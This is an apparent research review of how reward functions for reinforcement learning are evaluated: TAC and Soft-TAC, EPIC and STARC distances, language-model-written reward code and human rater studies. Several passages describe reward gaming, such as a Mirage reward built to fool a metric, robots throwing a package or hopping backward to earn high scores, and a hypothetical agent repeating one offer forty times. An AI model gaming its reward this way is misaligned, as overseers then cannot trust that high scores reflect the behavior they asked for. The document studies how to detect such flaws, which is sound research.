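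Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, built the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) from a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties. A person compares pairs of trajectories, though not necessarily every possible pair. The reward implies its own preferences, because adding up the discounted rewards along a trajectory gives its return, and a higher return counts as preferred. The software then counts four kinds of pairs:

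- P pairs are concordant, meaning that the person and the reward prefer the same trajectory.
- Q pairs are discordant, meaning that they prefer different ones.
- X₀ pairs are tied for the reward but not for the person.
- Y₀ pairs are tied for the person but not for the reward.

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. A successful trip has a return of 10, staying parked has 0, and a crash has −50. A fourth option succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, so its expected return is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. The reward ranks this gamble above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked than accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash.

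| Pair | Higher return | Person prefers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success and gamble | Success (10 against 4) | Success | Concordant |
| Success and parked | Success (10 against 0) | Success | Concordant |
| Success and crash | Success (10 against −50) | Success | Concordant |
| Gamble and parked | Gamble (4 against 0) | Parked | Discordant |
| Gamble and crash | Gamble (4 against −50) | Gamble | Concordant |
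| Parked and crash | Parked (0 against −50) | Parked | Concordant |

With five concordant pairs, one discordant pair and no ties, TAC is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Raising the crash penalty above 90 points would correct the discordant pair, because the gamble's expected return would fall below 0, and TAC would rise to 1. Testing the trained agent might not reveal the flaw in the original penalty, since an agent that can always drive safely will do so under either penalty.

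Ties matter when a language model answers only "yes" or "no". If a model gives the successful trip a 1 and both the parked car and the crash a 0, its rewards never reverse the person's ranking, but they don't distinguish parking from crashing. With P = 2, Q = 0 and X₀ = 1, TAC is 2 / √(3 × 2) = 0.82. For the labeler that always answers "no", every pair is tied and TAC is 0 / 0, which is undefined.

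TAC can also compare two rewards, with one standing in for the person. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this for the insulin task. If there were no ties, their 0.85 would mean that the two rewards ordered about 92% of pairs the same way, and their 0.27 would mean about 64%. They chose TAC partly because training was expensive and partly because TAC reflects how a reward ranks all the sampled trajectories, while a trained policy shows only the behavior that the reward ranks highest.

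A person can't rank thousands of trajectories, so Muslimani and colleagues tested how many are enough. In a small grid world, they computed TAC for 54 rewards using 1,200 trajectories and again using smaller samples. On average, the scores from 12 trajectories had a correlation of 0.83 with the scores from 1,200. The correlation rose to 0.93 with 25 trajectories and 0.98 with 100. They used the task's own performance score in place of an expert's preferences, so these results do not include the inconsistency of a real person. Other tasks may need more trajectories, because this one had a single simple goal.

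### Changes to a reward that leave TAC unchanged

Doubling every reward doubles every return but keeps them in the same order, so TAC does not change. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step doesn't change TAC either if all the trajectories are the same length. If their lengths differ, a positive constant favors longer ones. For example, a bonus of 1 per message could give a long, failed negotiation a higher return than a quick sale.

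Potential-based shaping, which designers use to speed up learning, also preserves TAC. Designers give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. For the bicycle seller, the potential might be the buyer's latest offer. With γ close to 1, this adds about 20 points when the offer rises by $20 and subtracts about 20 when it falls by $20, so an agent cannot gain points by moving the offer up and down.

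Over a whole trajectory, the added terms are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel out. In an endless run, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on the starting state. If all trajectories start from the same state, every return shifts by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. Muslimani and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If trajectories with returns of 10 and 8 instead start in states with potentials of 5 and 0, shaping changes the returns to 5 and 8 and reverses their order.

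This property matters because reward programs often contain such bonuses. A metric affected by these bonuses could give different scores to two programs that call for the same behavior, and a designer might then reject a good reward because of a harmless difference.

### Does a TAC score help people choose and tune rewards?

Muslimani and colleagues first tested TAC with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who chose rewards for an agent on a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to spend as little time hungry as possible, but it cannot eat while thirsty. Participants read a ranking of 12 trajectories, supposedly from a domain expert, and then repeatedly chose between two reward functions. Each person worked under three conditions, seeing the reward functions alone, with their TAC scores, or with the scores and a chart comparing the rankings.

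Participants picked the reward that trained the better agent 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% of the time when they also saw TAC, and 95% of the time when they saw both TAC and the chart. On a seven-point scale, they rated the workload 3.19 with the functions alone, 1.96 with TAC, and 1.83 with TAC and the chart.

The test favored TAC in two ways. The "expert" ranking came from the same performance score that decided which agent was better, so the TAC values given to participants already reflected the correct answers. The choices were also lopsided, since in 11 of the 12 pairs the worse reward trained agents that were hungry almost the entire time. The study shows that practitioners struggle to predict behavior from a formula and that a single number helps them, but it does not test how well TAC works with a real person's preferences.

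In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used human preferences and a harder task, the game Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to touch down on a landing pad. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of video clips and chose the better landing in each. Eleven practitioners then adjusted eight weights in the reward function for features such as distance from the pad, tilt, engine use and crashing. All of them could see the return their weights gave each trajectory, and six also saw a TAC score that updated after every change.

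The team trained agents on each person's final reward. Agents from the TAC group landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the other group (p = 0.042). Participants reported about 30% less workload with TAC. But in the individual results, TAC and success were less closely connected than the averages suggest.

| TAC of final reward | Landing success | Saw TAC while tuning? |
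|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 99% | Yes |
| 0.76 | 100% | Yes |
| 0.75 | 60% | Yes |
| 0.73 | 17% | Yes |
| 0.68 | 0% | No |
| 0.64 | 99% | No |
| 0.62 | 100% | Yes |
| 0.61 | 0% | No |
| 0.42 | 0% | Yes |
| 0.41 | 0% | No |
| 0.24 | 0% | No |

Rewards with a TAC below 0.5 always failed and the two highest-scoring rewards led to near-perfect landing, but between 0.6 and 0.75 the score did not predict the outcome. The rewards that scored 0.68 and 0.62 gave identical weights to distance, leg contact, crashing and safe landing. The 0.68 reward also penalized engine use and put a larger penalty on tilt, and its agents never landed on the pad.

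TAC measures whether a reward ranks trajectories in the right order, not whether an agent can learn from it. The reward that scored 0.73 gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. An agent would have to land safely by luck before it had anything to learn from, which probably explains much of the agent's low success rate.

People chose or tuned the rewards in both studies without a language model, so the results concern rewards in general. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) applied TAC to many reward programs that a language model, GPT-4o, wrote for a racing game. The software trained agents only on the programs with the highest TAC, which saved computing time. The preferences came from GPT-4.1, which compared recordings of earlier agents, so a high TAC meant agreement with another model's judgment rather than a person's.

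### Training a reward to maximize TAC

Participants in the Lunar Lander study revised their weights 44 times on average even with TAC to guide them, so Muslimani and colleagues also developed a way to learn the weights automatically. Ordinary TAC is unsuitable for this, because it changes only when a pair switches between agreement and disagreement. Most small adjustments to a weight leave it exactly where it was, which gives a training algorithm no direction to follow. Soft-TAC replaces the count with a smooth curve:

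Soft-TAC = the average over all pairs of y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second. The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and α controls how steeply it rises. With α = 1, a pair contributes 0.96 if the preferred trajectory's return is 2 points higher than the other's, 0.10 if it is 0.1 points higher, and −0.96 if it is 2 points lower. For data without ties, every contribution approaches 1 or −1 as α grows, and the average approaches TAC.

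Rewards are usually learned from preferences by fitting the Bradley–Terry model with a cross-entropy loss, which keeps growing as the reward becomes more confidently wrong about a pair. A single mislabeled pair can therefore change the weights a lot. Soft-TAC's curve flattens out, so such a pair has almost no effect. In a toy example with four correct labels and one wrong one, the weight rose steadily under Soft-TAC, while under cross-entropy the wrong label kept undoing most of the progress. The drawback of the flattening is that a correct label also has less effect when the reward is badly wrong about it.

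Muslimani and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, random labeling errors do not change which reward is best according to Soft-TAC. The loss for a pair is L = 1 − y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)), and flipping the label changes it to 2 − L. If people mislabel the pair with probability η, the expected loss is

(1 − η)L + η(2 − L) = (1 − 2η)L + 2η

When η is below 0.5, the multiplier 1 − 2η is positive, so a lower L is still better. A reward with L = 0 on every pair is therefore best under both noisy and clean labels.

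The proof allows the error rate to vary from pair to pair but requires it to stay below 50% for each, so it does not cover cases in which most raters make the same mistake, such as shoppers who believe a chatbot's false claim about a screen. The reward model must also be able to agree with every true preference. If it can't, pairs with few labeling errors count for more than pairs with many, and these errors can change which reward comes out best. The proof also requires α to approach infinity, because otherwise L never reaches 0. The experiments used α = 1, so the proof does not strictly apply to them.

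In those experiments, Soft-TAC did as well as cross-entropy or better. In Lunar Lander, its agents landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for cross-entropy, but the difference was not statistically significant. Agents trained with the game's standard reward landed there 100% of the time. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot task, the two methods scored 1,011 and 991, far below the 2,540 reached with the standard reward. Soft-TAC had a clear advantage in Gran Turismo 7, where its agents' fastest laps averaged 271 seconds, compared with 278 for cross-entropy. The preferences in that test came from comparing lap times rather than from human judgments.

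### Distances from a reference reward

When experimenters have a reference reward, they can compare it with another reward step by step. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, since a reward and its double differ greatly in size while calling for the same behavior. Gleave and colleagues solved this with the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which first removes any potential-based shaping by converting each reward R to a standard form:

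C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here a is the action that leads from state s to state s′, the capital letters S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random, and E is the average over those draws. The formula adds what an average step from the new state would earn and subtracts what an average step from the old state would earn. Shaping changes these averages by amounts that cancel its effect on the step itself. EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards over a sample of steps and turns it into a distance:

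D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. In a maze task, agents trained on two learned rewards at distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the reference did almost as well as agents trained on the reference. Agents trained on rewards at 0.57 and 0.78 did far worse. Gleave and colleagues also proved an upper limit on regret that shrinks to zero as the distance does. Regret is how much a user loses, according to the reference, when an agent optimizes the other reward.

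EPIC ignores which steps are possible in a particular environment. A successor, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), accounts for this, and the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes DARD as more predictive. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that EPIC's limit on regret depends on the size of the numbers in the reward rather than on the gap between the best and worst policies, so a small distance can still allow a large loss relative to that gap. Their family of distances, also called STARC, is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and it sets upper and lower limits on the worst-case loss.

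Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, EPIC and DARD each had a correlation of 0.78 with regret, while a comparable version of STARC had a correlation of 0.86. STARC is harder to estimate in larger environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between the reference reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, when it should have been 0. The estimate for the reference's exact opposite was 1.71, so the estimates ranked the rewards sensibly, but their sizes were unreliable.

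Researchers have begun to apply these distances to rewards from large models. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses EPIC to show that additional training brings the rewards of models that process both images and text closer to a reference reward. But Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that such a reference is rarely available outside benchmarks.

A reference can also be wrong. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined standard rewards for making a simulated humanoid walk and crawl, and found that simple scripted policies earned high scores by hopping while facing backward or rocking in place.

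### Only the sampled trajectories count

Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage to defeat their own metric. It is identical to the reference except near one spot in the maze, on the far side of a wall, where it gives more reward than the true goal does. Its EPIC distance from the reference depends on whose steps are sampled.

| Source of the sampled steps | EPIC distance of Mirage from the reference |
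|---|---|
| An expert that heads straight for the goal | 0.00005 |
| An agent that moves at random | 0.017 |
| A mixture of the two | 0.397 |

The expert never goes near the false goal and the random agent rarely gets that far, so Mirage looks almost perfect on either sample. The mixture reveals the difference because it includes agents that get around the wall and then wander. Agents trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst reward in the experiment.

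Labeling accuracy, kappa, pairwise accuracy and TAC measure agreement only on the examples used to compute them, and a test of the trained agent covers only the situations that arise during the test. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend choosing different kinds of trajectories, and they collected theirs from agents partly trained on different rewards. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) instead computes TAC on trajectories that agents produced during training, so its scores cover only the behavior those agents tried.

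Even a broad sample can't include behavior that nobody has thought of and no agent has yet produced. If none of the bicycle seller's test negotiations contains an agent that sends "$400, please" forty times, a reward that scores this behavior highly can still get a perfect result on all of these metrics. Training can then lead the agent to that behavior, because it searches for whatever the reward scores highest.

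## When a language model writes the reward as code, do people see the behavior they asked for?

People who watch a trained agent can notice faults that nobody wrote a metric for. Several research teams have asked people to judge agents trained on reward programs. Most of these agents are simulated robots, which are easy to show on video. Their instructions often cover how to do a task as well as what to achieve.

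### From an instruction to a reward program

To write a reward program, a language model needs the user's instruction and enough of the simulator's source code to know what it can measure, such as the positions of a robot and a box. For the instruction "push the box to the door", it might write:

reward = 1 × (closeness of robot to box) + 3 × (closeness of box to door) + 10 if the box reaches the door

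The 10-point bonus alone would be hard to learn from, like the Lunar Lander reward that gave points only for a safe landing. The closeness terms give partial credit along the way, which makes the reward "dense". In *TEXT2REWARD*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced a system that turns a plain-language goal into dense reward code.

Eureka, from 2023, added an automatic search:

1. A language model writes a batch of reward programs.
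2. The software trains a policy on each of them.
3. It keeps the program whose policy does best on a separate measure of success.
4. It gives that program back to the language model, with statistics on how each part of the reward changed during training, and asks for a better batch.

According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), Eureka, which used GPT-4, matched human experts' rewards in 83% of 29 simulated environments. But a person must supply the measure of success used in step 3 of the search. Checking whether a box has reached a door is easy, but writing a formula for whether the robot pushed it gently is much harder.

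### Completing the task in the wrong way

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* that a reward program can produce a policy that completes the task but ignores much of the instruction. In one task, a humanoid robot had to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a destination while staying in contact with it. Policies trained on Eureka's rewards delivered the package in 95% of attempts, but in the team's example the robot threw it. These policies scored only 0.29 out of 1 for following the instruction.

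Eureka's language model receives only numbers, not images of the robot, and a throw can produce much the same numbers as a push that ends in the same place. The Reward Design Agent uses a similar search but adds a vision-language model that examines frames from each run, scores each step of the task and describes what went wrong.

In one round, the humanoid moved the package by leaning its torso on it. The system then rewrote the code to multiply the reward for forward movement by the lower of the two hands' contact scores, so that pushing with the torso alone would earn almost no reward. The final policies always delivered the package and scored 0.67 for following the instruction.

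Across four humanoid tasks, the Reward Design Agent averaged 0.70 for following instructions and Eureka averaged 0.47, although Eureka completed the tasks slightly more often (52% against 42%). GPT-4.1 scored instruction-following from videos, with no human raters, and its scores for a basketball task look wrong. It gave the Reward Design Agent's policies a perfect 1.00, which the grading guide reserved for videos in which the robot achieved every goal, but those policies never succeeded by the benchmark's own test. Lee and colleagues also report that learning to catch the ball kept the robot from exploring throws at the basket.

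Without the basketball task, the Reward Design Agent still leads, with an average of 0.60 against 0.46. But GPT-5 guided the revisions, and it may miss some of the same things as GPT-4.1. Lee and colleagues used different models for the two jobs to reduce this risk. A small panel of people would have been a stronger check.

### Rules that depend on what came before

Some instructions are impossible to express in an ordinary reward program, however well the language model writes code. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, studied this problem in three simulated tasks:

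- In Rescue World, a robot delivers food and medical kits. The user wants it to finish one type of supply before starting the next, and to avoid danger zones while carrying anything.
- In iTHOR, a household simulator, a robot moves apples and eggs from a table to a sink. It should alternate between the two, and keep away from a stool when handling eggs.
- In Kitchen, a version of the video game Overcooked, an agent makes a salad and should chop the ingredients in a set order, such as tomatoes, onions, then lettuce.

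An ordinary reward r(s, a), which the team calls flat, depends only on the current state s and the action a. Suppose the Rescue World robot has just made a delivery, both food and medical kits are still waiting, and the user wants it to fetch the same type of supply again. If the state does not record the last delivery, r(s, a) gives the same reward for fetching food whether the robot just delivered food or a medical kit, so it must be wrong in one of those situations. In the team's proof, too, two different sequences of subtasks lead to the same state, but the user wants a different next step after each.

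Their solution splits the reward in two. The high-level reward, r_H(o⁻, s, o), scores the choice of the next subtask o given the previous subtask o⁻, so it can add points when the robot fetches the same type of supply it just delivered. The low-level reward, r_L(s, o, a), scores each movement given the current subtask, so it can penalize going near the stool only when the robot is fetching or delivering an egg.

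The limit on flat rewards applies less strictly when the state reveals what the robot did earlier. If Rescue World starts with two of each supply and the map shows that one food parcel is gone, a program could infer that the robot began with food. It can't infer the order in this way for the alternating rule in iTHOR. Once an apple and an egg are in the sink, the kitchen looks the same whichever went in first, but the order determines whether the user wants an apple or an egg next.

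GPT-4o, which wrote the rewards, sometimes included workarounds for the missing information. One of its flat programs for iTHOR treated an apple as the last delivery whenever an apple was in the sink. After the robot delivers an apple and then an egg, this program encourages it to fetch a second egg. The code runs without errors and includes a bonus for alternating, so someone reading it quickly might miss the mistake.

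For each task, GPT-4o wrote 24 candidate rewards of each type. The software discarded candidates that had errors or used nonexistent variables, trained policies on the rest, and kept only the policies that completed the task. The team then scored these policies with reference rewards it had written by hand. A policy counted as expert-level if it earned the highest possible score.

| Task | Trained on the task reward alone | With a flat reward added | With a hierarchical reward added |
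|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | 0% | 12.5% | 69% |
| iTHOR | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Kitchen | 0% | 10% | 93% |

The Kitchen result shows that the hierarchical form also makes the code easier to write. A flat reward can express the chopping order, because the state shows which ingredients the agent has chopped. But only one of GPT-4o's flat programs did so correctly. A flat program has to use coordinates to determine whether the agent is chopping an onion, while a hierarchical program can check for the subtask "chop onion".

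These percentages count only candidates that produced a policy able to complete the task. In Rescue World, 69% is 9 of 13 policies and 12.5% is 1 of 8. As shares of all 24 candidates, they fall to 38% and 4%. The hierarchical form keeps its large lead, but a user who trained on a single unchecked candidate would probably not get the behavior they asked for.

### What outside raters saw

To find out whether people would notice the difference, Qian and colleagues recruited 40 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person read about either Rescue World or Kitchen and the rules for the agent, then answered questions to check that they had understood the rules. The team discarded the answers of anyone who failed, which left 15 people for each task.

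Participants in Rescue World watched six videos, three for each type of reward, and those in Kitchen watched four. They did not know how the researchers had trained the agents. After each video, they answered a question about what had happened in it and rated from 1 to 5 how well the agent had followed the rules.

| Rule | Flat reward | Hierarchical reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue World: finish one type of supply first | 2.42 | 4.76 |
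| Rescue World: overall | 3.46 | 4.64 |
| Kitchen: chopping order | 1.70 | 4.47 |

The two rewards got similar ratings for avoiding danger zones. A flat reward can express this rule because the state shows whether the robot is carrying something, which fits the missing-information explanation.

The raters were somewhat stricter than the reference reward. In Rescue World, 54% of hierarchical policies got perfect ratings on every rule from everyone who rated them, while 69% reached expert level on the reference reward. In Kitchen, the figures were 71% and 93%. Raters may have noticed awkward movements that the reference reward didn't account for, or been reluctant to give a 5.

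Every video showed an agent that had completed its task. This made the comparison cleaner, since a rater who sees an unfinished salad might mark down the chopping order too. But it also excluded the failures, which were more common with flat rewards. In one group of eight flat candidates in Kitchen, only two produced a policy that could finish the salad. The ratings therefore measure only how well successful agents followed the rules.

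These participants were third-party raters who judged the agents against rules the researchers had written. The rules were unusually clear. A person who types "deliver things in a sensible order" might mean something quite different.

### When the person who asked is also the judge

*ROSETTA* (Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) used first-party raters. Freelance annotators hired through Upwork watched a simulated robot arm and typed what they wanted changed, in any style they liked. One wrote, "Way too fast. Let's slow it down."

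Short comments like this often make sense only in context. After a failed attempt to push a ball to the center of a target, someone who says "no, get it to the center" is criticizing the attempt but keeping the same goal. ROSETTA therefore uses GPT-4o to rewrite the comment as a complete request, taking earlier requests into account. GPT-4o then plans the task in stages, and another model, o1-mini, writes several versions of the reward code. The software trains a policy on each version, and the annotator chooses the best of the resulting videos, rates it and makes the next request.

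The team collected 116 requests in 35 sequences and measured three things separately. Robotics experts read the code and judged whether it followed the request. The team trained policies to test whether a robot could learn from the reward. The annotators reported whether each new video satisfied them more than the previous one.

| Measure | 80 requests for short tasks | 36 requests for long tasks |
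|---|---|---|
| Experts' combined score for faithfulness | 78.1% | 78.6% |
| Average success rate of the best policy | 89.2% | 82.2% |
| Requests that left the annotator more satisfied | 84.8% | 88.8% |
| Satisfaction score out of 100 (50 = no change) | 76.4 | 92.4 |

The combined score multiplies the experts' ratings of how ROSETTA interpreted the request, planned the stages and wrote the code. It leaves out requests that the experts found hard to interpret, which are probably the ones ROSETTA was most likely to get wrong.

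A robot can have a perfect success rate at something the annotator did not ask for, because ROSETTA also writes the definition of success. This often happened when Srivastava and colleagues removed the step that rewrites comments. Without that step, the system tended to leave the old reward almost unchanged when a comment was worded unusually. The robot kept succeeding at the old goal, but the satisfaction score for requests that depended on context fell from 80 to 68.

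Annotators could also prefer a robot that failed. One asked for the robot to push a ball along the table to a spot next to a bin, instead of picking it up. Some of the trained policies had high success rates but picked up the ball and placed it there. The annotator chose a policy with a success rate of zero, which gently pushed the ball toward the bin but didn't get it there. This person evidently cared more about the pushing than the final position, though the request didn't make that clear. The reward program penalized the robot for opening its gripper, but the bonus for reaching the target outweighed that penalty.

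Across the experiments, annotators chose the policy with the highest success rate only 66% of the time. A developer who picked policies by success rate alone would often have missed the one the user preferred.

People also changed what they asked for. One annotator asked the robot to push a ball as far to the right as possible, then to push it with a spin, then to rotate it with the gripper, and finally to forget about the target and spin the ball in place. The satisfaction scores for these four requests were 87.5, 75, 50 and 100. Eureka and Text2Reward did about as well as ROSETTA when annotators wanted a correction to the existing goal, but worse when annotators changed the goal. Both systems were at a disadvantage because they were designed to refine a fixed goal over several rounds but got only one here.

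ROSETTA's subtitle refers to "unconstrained" language, but the team did limit what annotators could ask for:

- They couldn't make requests that depended on earlier events, such as pausing the gripper 2 cm above a ball before continuing down. The most successful agents trained on that request paused and never continued.
- They were not supposed to ask for several goals at once, or for long tasks in the short-task setting, though some did and the team kept some of these cases.
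- They had to tolerate some jitter in the robot's movements unless they specifically asked for it to be steadier.
- For short tasks, the team discouraged requests to let go of an object, because robots found this hard to learn.
- For long tasks, they could give feedback only about positions.

The ban on earlier events excludes the kind of rule that Qian and colleagues built their hierarchical rewards to handle, so the high satisfaction figures apply to requests that the team already thought the reward code could express. The figures are also based on the video the annotator picked as the best of several. If each of three independent attempts had a 50% chance of pleasing someone, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

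### Steering the code by choosing videos

People can also guide a reward program without describing what they want. In *ICPL* (In-Context Preference Learning; Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote six reward programs per round. A person watched a video of the agent trained on each one and picked the best and the worst. The model then used these choices, the code behind them and the training records to write six more programs. Five rounds required 49 comparisons between videos.

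In the first test, a task score that always picked the right video stood in for the person. This feedback improved the final score by an average of 27.4% across five standard robot tasks, compared with rewards written without feedback. With real volunteers, the improvement was 18.4%.

The averages make human feedback look more effective than it was in most tasks. The largest gain came from a task with a quadcopter, a small drone, where scores are so close to zero that a tiny change is a large percentage. Without that task, the average improvement was 21% with simulated choices and 9% with volunteers' choices. In two of the four remaining tasks, the volunteers' choices improved the score by only about 1%. Only five volunteers gave feedback on these tasks, so the figures may partly depend on who they were. The team had left out a task with a robot dog because viewers could not tell from the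 video whether it was following its commands.

Yu and colleagues also tested a request with no obvious formula, to make a humanoid "jump like a real human". Without human guidance, the system usually produced a robot that lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, which would pass a simple test of whether it had left the ground. The volunteer guiding the system rejected this behavior in the first round and chose a robot that seemed to be attempting a two-legged jump but never left the ground. A score for height would have discarded that robot, but later versions built on its movement and jumped with both legs.

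An earlier version of the paper, *ICPL* (2024), reports that 20 other people compared the jump produced with feedback to the best jump from rewards written without it. A volunteer had picked the jump made without feedback too, so both videos had benefited from human selection. The viewers saw the two videos in random order, and 17 of the 20 preferred the jump produced with feedback.

### How to design a rater study

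Researchers have to decide whose judgment they want. Third-party raters can judge whether behavior follows the words of an instruction, while first-party raters can judge whether it gives them what they wanted. Suppose the bicycle seller's agent turns down $350 and the bicycle stays unsold. An outsider who has read the instruction "stubborn but polite" would probably rate the agent highly, but the seller, who is moving house on Friday, would not.

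Showing the same video to the seller and outsiders would help locate the problem. If everyone is unhappy, the reward or the training has probably failed. If the outsiders approve and the seller doesn't, the instruction probably left something out.

Third-party raters are easier to recruit in large numbers, and researchers can check that they have understood the rule. First-party raters are harder to replace because they are judging the behavior against their own wish. Their standards may also shift as they watch, as happened with the annotator and the spinning ball. Researchers can limit this shift by asking them to write down what they want, and how much each part matters, before they see any results.

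Raters should not know which method produced a video, even if they wrote the original request, and they should see the videos in random order. When they compare a new video with an old one, they may also expect an improvement. To check for this, researchers could occasionally show them a new run of the old policy. If satisfaction still goes up, part of the measured improvement comes from expectation.

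Kwon and colleagues' pilot used an agent trained toward the opposite style as its comparison. An agent trained only to complete the task is a better choice because it shows how often people would get the behavior by luck. In Rescue World, one in five task-only agents finished one type of supply before starting the next, slightly more than the 12.5% of agents trained on flat rewards. In Kitchen, none followed the chopping order. Qian and colleagues' raters did not watch the task-only agents, so the ratings alone can't show whether a flat reward was better than no behavior reward.

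A choice between two videos can reveal small differences, but the viewers who preferred the two-legged jump did not report whether it looked human. A rating from 1 to 5 would have addressed that question, although good systems soon score near the top of the scale. The hierarchical reward in Rescue World averaged 4.76, so its rating could hardly have risen much even if the agent had improved a lot. It also helps to ask about each part of the request separately. Qian and colleagues' overall ratings alone would not have shown that the two rewards differed on the order of deliveries but hardly at all on safety.

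**Which policies to show.** A fair test of what users would receive shows them a random sample of results, including failures. If researchers show only agents that completed the task, they should also report how many did, because

share of good results = share that complete the task × share of those that people approve of

The same applies when a person picks a favorite from several videos. The rating is then for the best of several attempts, so a user who receives only one should expect a worse result.

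**Sample size.** If people have no real preference between two videos, the share choosing either one will still vary by chance. With n independent choices, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

With 20 people, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points, so chance alone would rarely produce a vote of 17 to 3. Smaller effects require far more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting that 60% of people prefer one video, a study needs about 194 independent choices.

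Several ratings from the same person do not count as independent, because a generous rater tends to be generous every time. If each of k people gives m ratings, and the correlation between one person's ratings is ρ, the effective number of ratings is

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Fifteen people who each rate three videos give 45 ratings, but if the correlation between one person's ratings (ρ) is 0.5, these carry only as much information as about 22 independent ratings. Qian and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging each person's ratings before comparing the two rewards.

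The number of policies tested matters as much as the number of viewers. The 20 viewers of the jumping robots compared one video from each method. Recruiting 200 viewers would have given a more precise answer about those two videos, but the method's video could still have come from a lucky run. To test the method, the team would need to repeat the whole process and have viewers compare the results of each run. That takes a lot of time and computation because each repeat involves training new policies. Yu and colleagues' volunteers waited several hours between sets of videos.

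## What follows when automated scores and human raters disagree?

Automated scores and human ratings of the same behavior often conflict, and experimenters then have to work out which is wrong. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) scored simulated robots in three ways, and each gave a different result.

ROOT, like Eureka, has a language model write reward programs and revise them after each round of training. A video-language model, which can interpret video as well as text, describes how each trained robot moves. The system records every attempt, so it can return to an earlier program when a revision makes the movement worse. The team compared ROOT with five other systems on seven tasks, five of which asked for a particular gait. They used three kinds of score:

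- A program used simulator data, such as when each foot touched the ground, to calculate how accurately the robot performed the gait.
- A panel of three video-language models watched each robot from three angles and rated its posture and limb coordination from 1 to 5.
- For three of the gaits, people watched pairs of videos, one from ROOT and one from another system, and chose the one that better matched the instruction.

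| Gait | System | Simulator measurement | Panel rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | ROOT | 86.8% | 4.67 |
| Trot | Language2Reward | 9.8% | 4.61 |
| Trot | LAPP | 0.0% | 3.94 |
| Crab-crawl | ROOT | 47.7% | 4.44 |
| Crab-crawl | Text2Reward | 65.2% | 2.72 |
| Spider-creep | ROOT | 35.5% | 3.89 |
| Spider-creep | LAPP | 54.4% | 3.89 |

### What each score measures

LAPP's trot got nearly 4 out of 5 from the panel and 0% from the simulator. Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that ratings from video-language models cannot establish correct coordination on their own. That is probably right, but the 0% is less damning than it looks. The trot measurement multiplies four scores, each between 0 and 1:

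accuracy = 100 × survival × speed × foot contact × smoothness

A single zero makes the product zero, so a robot with perfect footwork could score 0% for moving at the wrong speed, even though the panel would be right to rate its coordination highly. Language2Reward's 9.8% could come from one very low score or from four mediocre ones, since four scores of 0.56 also multiply to 9.8%. The four separate scores would show which. Human votes would help too, but people did not rate the trot.

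The panel's ratings are also flawed because they hardly distinguish between systems. Five of the six systems scored between 4.50 and 4.67 for the trot. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 language-model judges on written answers and found that ratings of single answers varied between runs and often tied. Averaging three judges' ratings, as the ROOT team did, reduces the variation but does little to separate systems that all score near the top.

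For the crab-crawl, the simulator measurement is the more doubtful score because it adds a requirement that the instruction didn't include. It gives higher scores to robots that move the two legs on the same side together, but the instruction specified only sideways movement with "coordinated leg movements" and a low, stable body. The measurement is a fair reference for the trot because that instruction specified which legs should move together.

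Excluding ties, people preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of votes, depending on the gait. They favored it on the crab-crawl and spider-creep even though another system had more accurate foot contact on each. Sadikoglu and colleagues suggest that foot contact does not fully capture what people look for. The votes are weak evidence for this, because the team pooled ROOT's comparisons with all the other systems. If 70% of voters preferred ROOT to each of four weaker systems and only 30% preferred it to Text2Reward, ROOT would still win 62% of the votes. Some of the comparisons were with weak systems, since two scored below 2% on the crab-crawl measurement. It would also take nearly 10,000 independent votes to rule out chance as the explanation for a 51% preference.

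### Keeping the evaluator independent of the reward

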